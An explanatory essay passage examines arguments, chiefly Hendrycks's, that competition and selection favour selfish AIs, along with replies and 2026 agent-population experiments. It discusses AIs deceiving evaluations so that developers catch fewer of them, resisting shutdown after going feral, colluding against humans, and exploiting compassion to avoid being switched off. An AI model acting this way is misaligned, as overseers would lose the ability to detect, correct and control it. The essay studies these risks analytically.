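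He also doubts that far-sighted people will have more influence than everyone else. Careful altruists know their plans could go wrong and their values might be mistaken, so they have reason to avoid drastic steps. People with short-term goals can take such steps without thinking much about the distant future. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

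Finally, well-meaning planners could hold all the power and still fail, because they might be unable to give a general AI the values they intended or might later regret the values they chose. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on whether the future will be good. Tomasik's comparison with today's elites therefore works better as a default assumption than as a forecast.

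### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A type of agent may lose its resources to rivals until it dies out, or it may survive, perhaps without declining in number, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. For example, the spender with the 1% growth rate ends up with only 2% of the total, but she is almost three times as rich as when she started.

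Weinersmith's cars and Alexander's rat artists die out. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to keep roughly an equal share. Christiano thinks short-term selfishness will lose influence and altruism will gain it. In his reply to Christiano, Tomasik expects some compassion to survive as a minority concern.

Tomasik's reply to Christiano is in tension with his forecast, earlier in the essay, that concern for the powerless will probably fade, though that forecast applies only in Hanson's Malthusian scenario. The reply also appears in a part of the essay that cites works from 2016 and 2017, so Tomasik wrote it years after the original 2013 version.

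The condition matters because Christiano's altruists need a time when they can stop competing. Shulman's Eudaimonians can stop when they run out of reachable galaxies. In a population of uploads that lived at subsistence and could copy themselves without limit, a compassionate mind would have to spend everything it earned on competing, so its compassion could survive as a value without ever helping anyone.

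Bostrom suggests that less efficient agents might survive a struggle for resources by joining a coalition that later won, if its members could commit to it permanently and prove they had. The winners would then protect them for good. Animals and simple digital minds have nothing to offer such a coalition, so their safety would depend on a member making their protection a condition of joining.

Bostrom regards even a shrinking share for compassionate agents as a disaster, because fitter agents would use up resources that could have supported better lives. If the main aim is to reduce suffering, that share matters less than whether the growing majority runs minds that suffer.

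### Drift without selection

Even if altruists remain a faction in the year 2500, Tomasik expects their values to be very different from today's. Human values face little selection pressure now, but he notes that they still change considerably because societies shift unpredictably.

Bostrom describes what it would take to stop such changes from eroding a population's values. If some agents lose the values in question, or have offspring without them, at least as many others must move in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1% of compassionate lineages lose their compassion in each generation and 0.1% of the other lineages acquire it. The compassionate share, s, settles where the two flows are equal:

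0.01 × s = 0.001 × (1 − s), so s = 1/11, or about 9%.

This happens even if everyone is compassionate at the start and no group reproduces faster than another.

Far-sighted altruists could try to prevent value drift by checking the values of every successor. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care what their successors value would skip this work, so the checking could put altruists at a competitive disadvantage. People would also disagree about whether to check. Tomasik expects some to welcome future changes in values as moral progress, and others to be horrified that nobody still cares about things they cherish.

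## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AIs

Tomasik's essay mentions only briefly that selection might continue among competing AIs. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, builds a full argument around that possibility. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures.
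2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in limited situations, and AI development is not one of them.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future. He argues that even if some developers built altruistic AIs, others would build less altruistic ones that would outcompete them.

Humans would then be among the powerless, roughly as animals are in Tomasik's essay. This overlap is not evidence that Tomasik influenced Hendrycks, whose reference list of 87 works includes none by Tomasik. Both writers cite Bostrom.

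### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would spread more slowly and disappear. The killing is selfish in Hendrycks's sense even though lions don't think about genes.

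On this view, even a worker bee that dies defending its hive is selfish, because the relatives it saves carry much of the same information. AIs that helped each other but not humans would count as selfish for the same reason. An AI that took over a person's job would also count as selfish, even if it didn't know what a human is.

Such a broad definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because it covers both an AI that puts a clerk out of work and one that takes power from everybody. Evidence that AIs will do the first is not evidence that they will do the second.

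### How AIs meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Where all three hold, selection follows, in any material:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AIs, so they will build or adapt many kinds.
2. **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data. Exact copying is unnecessary.
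3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. People adopt, copy and imitate the AIs that are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

Car designs and musical genres also meet these conditions without threatening anyone. Hendrycks replies that AIs can act for themselves, might one day exist without people and could compete with them. He accepts that the intensity of selection is still an open question. It depends on how fast AIs change, how much they vary and how hard their makers compete.

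In Hendrycks's main example, companies give their AIs goals together with constraints. A careful company tells its AI "don't break the law", and a careless one tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also make money from crimes that would go unnoticed. Other companies then copy the more profitable AI.

He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. This shows that developers chose performance over transparency, but not that selfish systems outcompeted others.

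### The Price equation

To support the three conditions, Hendrycks cites an equation that George Price published in 1970, but he does not write it out. It says how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, and E means the average over all agents. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes during copying.

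Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a population of AIs has weak constraints (z = 1) and half has strong ones (z = 0), so that z̄ is the weakly constrained share. Weakly constrained agents leave 1.1 copies each and the others leave 1. Average fitness is then 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025. If copies are exact, the share rises by

0.025 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.024,

from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. After fifty generations the weakly constrained agents outnumber the rest by 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1, which puts their share at about 99%. At one generation a month, that would take just over four years.

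Now suppose that developers find 10% of the weakly constrained copies in each generation and retrain them to have strong constraints. The second term becomes

(0.5 × 1.1 × −0.1) ÷ 1.05 ≈ −0.052,

which is more than twice the gain from selection. The share falls to about 47% and keeps falling. The break-even rate for eliminating weak constraints is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If developers caught only 5%, the weakly constrained share would settle at 45%.

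The dispute is therefore about relative strengths. If weakly constrained agents left 1.5 copies instead of 1.1, developers would have to correct a third of them each generation. Deception matters because it lowers the number developers catch. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's software, which cut a car's emissions only during official tests. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until its release.

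### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Selection has produced much cooperation, as Tomasik stresses. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the usual causes of cooperation would make AIs cooperate with each other and not with people.

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity would fail once AIs could do everything better than people, because the AIs would gain little by returning favours. He compares the relationship to the one between people and ravens, who rarely cooperate.

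Hendrycks gets Hamilton's rule backwards in his discussion of kin selection. For altruism to evolve, the ratio of cost to benefit must be less than relatedness, but he says it must be greater. Taken literally, his version would make sacrifices for strangers evolve more easily than sacrifices for family. The correct rule supports his conclusion, because an AI shares almost none of its inherited information with a human but much of it with its own copies.

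Group selection favours groups whose members help each other, but a group of AIs that included less capable humans would lose to a group without them. Chimpanzees are often kind to members of their own troop and vicious towards outsiders.

Hendrycks points out that moral reasoning would lead more intelligent AIs to treat people well only if three things are true: moral truths exist and reason can find them, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. A utilitarian AI might conclude that digital minds produce more pleasure from the same resources, and so replace humanity with them. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie but do nothing to help people flourish. These are good reasons not to rely on moral progress, though they don't show that it will fail.

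### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks also predicts "fitness convergence". If AIs could edit their own code, some might change themselves to value their own spread above everything else. He expects these AIs to outcompete any that value other things, such as beauty or friendship, until fitness is the only goal left.

Christiano's argument from patience supports the opposite conclusion. If AIs with long-term goals copied themselves as eagerly as AIs that valued only their own spread, the covariance between values and number of copies would be zero, and selection would not change how common those values are. Valuing anything other than fitness is "self-destructive", as Hendrycks calls it, only for agents that spend resources on their other values during the competition.

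For people who live during the competition, it may make little difference who is right, because both kinds of AI would put growth first.

### Wild selection or breeding

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He wanted any such model to include two facts. The first is that people keep and recommend AIs that please them, so for a while AIs will evolve to please. The second is that people can use contracts that tie an agent's rewards to its results, as they do with employees. Such contracts might get excellent work from AIs that don't mind risk, and a fair amount from those that do. If AIs stopped working altogether, people would stop investing in them.

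Both suggestions weaken the case for selfishness, but an AI can please people without serving them. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful as a trait that could help an AI spread. Contracts are similarly limited because they work only as well as people can measure results.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, have since built an economic model in which firms use AI to make and promote more AI. In the model, machines programmed to divert production towards machines can displace those that produce efficiently, even though every firm wants only profit. They find that transparency is crucial to whether market competition can restrain AIs.

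Boudry and Friederich's 2025 article *The Selfish Machine?*, in *Philosophical Studies*, accepts that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but if a dog attacks people, breeders kill it or stop it from reproducing, so most breeds have become meek. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people similarly still decide which AIs to develop and release. Boudry's 2025 essay *The Selfish Machine* adds that customers mostly want friendly, harmless AIs, and that companies rush to fix chatbots that behave dangerously.

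Competition can even improve safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

Hendrycks anticipates the breeding objection in an appendix, where he replies that competition constrains the people who choose AIs. A company that picks a safer but less profitable AI may lose to one that doesn't, so companies' choices reflect what helps them compete more than what they would ideally want. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

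This reply is persuasive where safety isn't profitable. Airlines have a reason to prevent crashes, which are public and kill their own customers, but an AI that quietly deceives a regulator harms outsiders and may please its owner. Breeders also select only for what they can see, as Darwin noted in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army might breed AIs to kill. But they are right that the direction of selection depends on what the choosers reward, and Hendrycks does not show that choosers will usually reward selfishness.

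Boudry and Friederich also think the argument from deception may be circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But selection needs only a few such agents to start, and ordinary variation might produce them.

The two sides agree that AIs could evolve a drive for self-preservation and resist being switched off if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power or money. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AIs able to evolve this way could appear soon. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they think any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for AIs that escape, much as antibiotics selected for resistant bacteria. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying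 Yet?* that many of their examples are cases of breeding, because people set the tests and control reproduction at each stage.

### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents, all copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a randomly reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

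In one market, wrong answers cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the other market, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The average agent began by writing 309 tokens a round, which would have bankrupted it in five rounds. By the end, the average was 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Successful prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

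Accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get these problems right, so selection for brevity also selected for error. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and never learned the payment rules. In a control group, where Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that random rewording did not cause the collapse.

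The experiment partly supports both sides. Selection changed behaviour without any selfish intent, as Hendrycks predicts, and in the token market it produced cheap agents that were useless to their customers. But the market that punished mistakes produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Breeders may get the behaviour they reward, along with any side effects. The study used only one model and one task, and the agents never interacted.

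Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied agents that do affect each other. They asked three language models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict, telling them to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs, for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs per setting.

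In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a contributor gets back only 2/4 = 0.5 of her own unit in a group of four, and 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. The other games involve preventing a shared disaster and harvesting a shared resource. In the results below, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

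| Game | Public-spirited share, groups of 4 | Public-spirited share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish prompts dominated all three games in large groups. In small groups, some happened to contain only public-spirited agents, and these did so well that others copied them. This is group selection, and it helped public-spirited agents in two of the three games. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate, unlike the fishers of Alanya, who could see who was cheating. They also acted selfishly on behalf of their users, so the study shows how competition between people could spread selfish agents, but it doesn't show how AIs might turn against people.

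Other settings favour cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperative strategies usually dominated. A player in that game can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate in the next round, which is much harder in a large, anonymous group.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each agent served a different user. Across 77 scenarios, such as sharing a clinic's calendar, the teams did worse in every type of setting. The study is relevant to the harm caused by divided loyalties, but it does not test selection over generations.

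### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks recommends several overlapping safeguards because he expects each to be imperfect. They include training AIs to weigh several moral views, adding an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, inspecting the inner workings of AIs, and regulating AI as strictly as aviation. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure.

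Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain any AI that tried to seize power. He bases it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how humans band together against bullies. The group would be useless if one AI became stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against people. To prevent that, he wants the AIs to depend on humans, but humans would have little to offer them, so developers would have to build in the dependence. Selection would then favour AIs that got around it.

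A Leviathan that did hold together might amount to a singleton, with the same danger for the powerless.

Hendrycks also advises against building AIs that can suffer and against giving AIs rights for the next several decades. He worries that AIs that say "ouch" or beg not to be switched off will win protection whether or not they feel anything, so selection could favour AIs that exploit human compassion. For Tomasik, failing to protect AIs that do suffer would be at least as serious a mistake. If learning brings pain, as he thinks, developers might create suffering AIs without meaning to, and withholding rights would leave those AIs unprotected.
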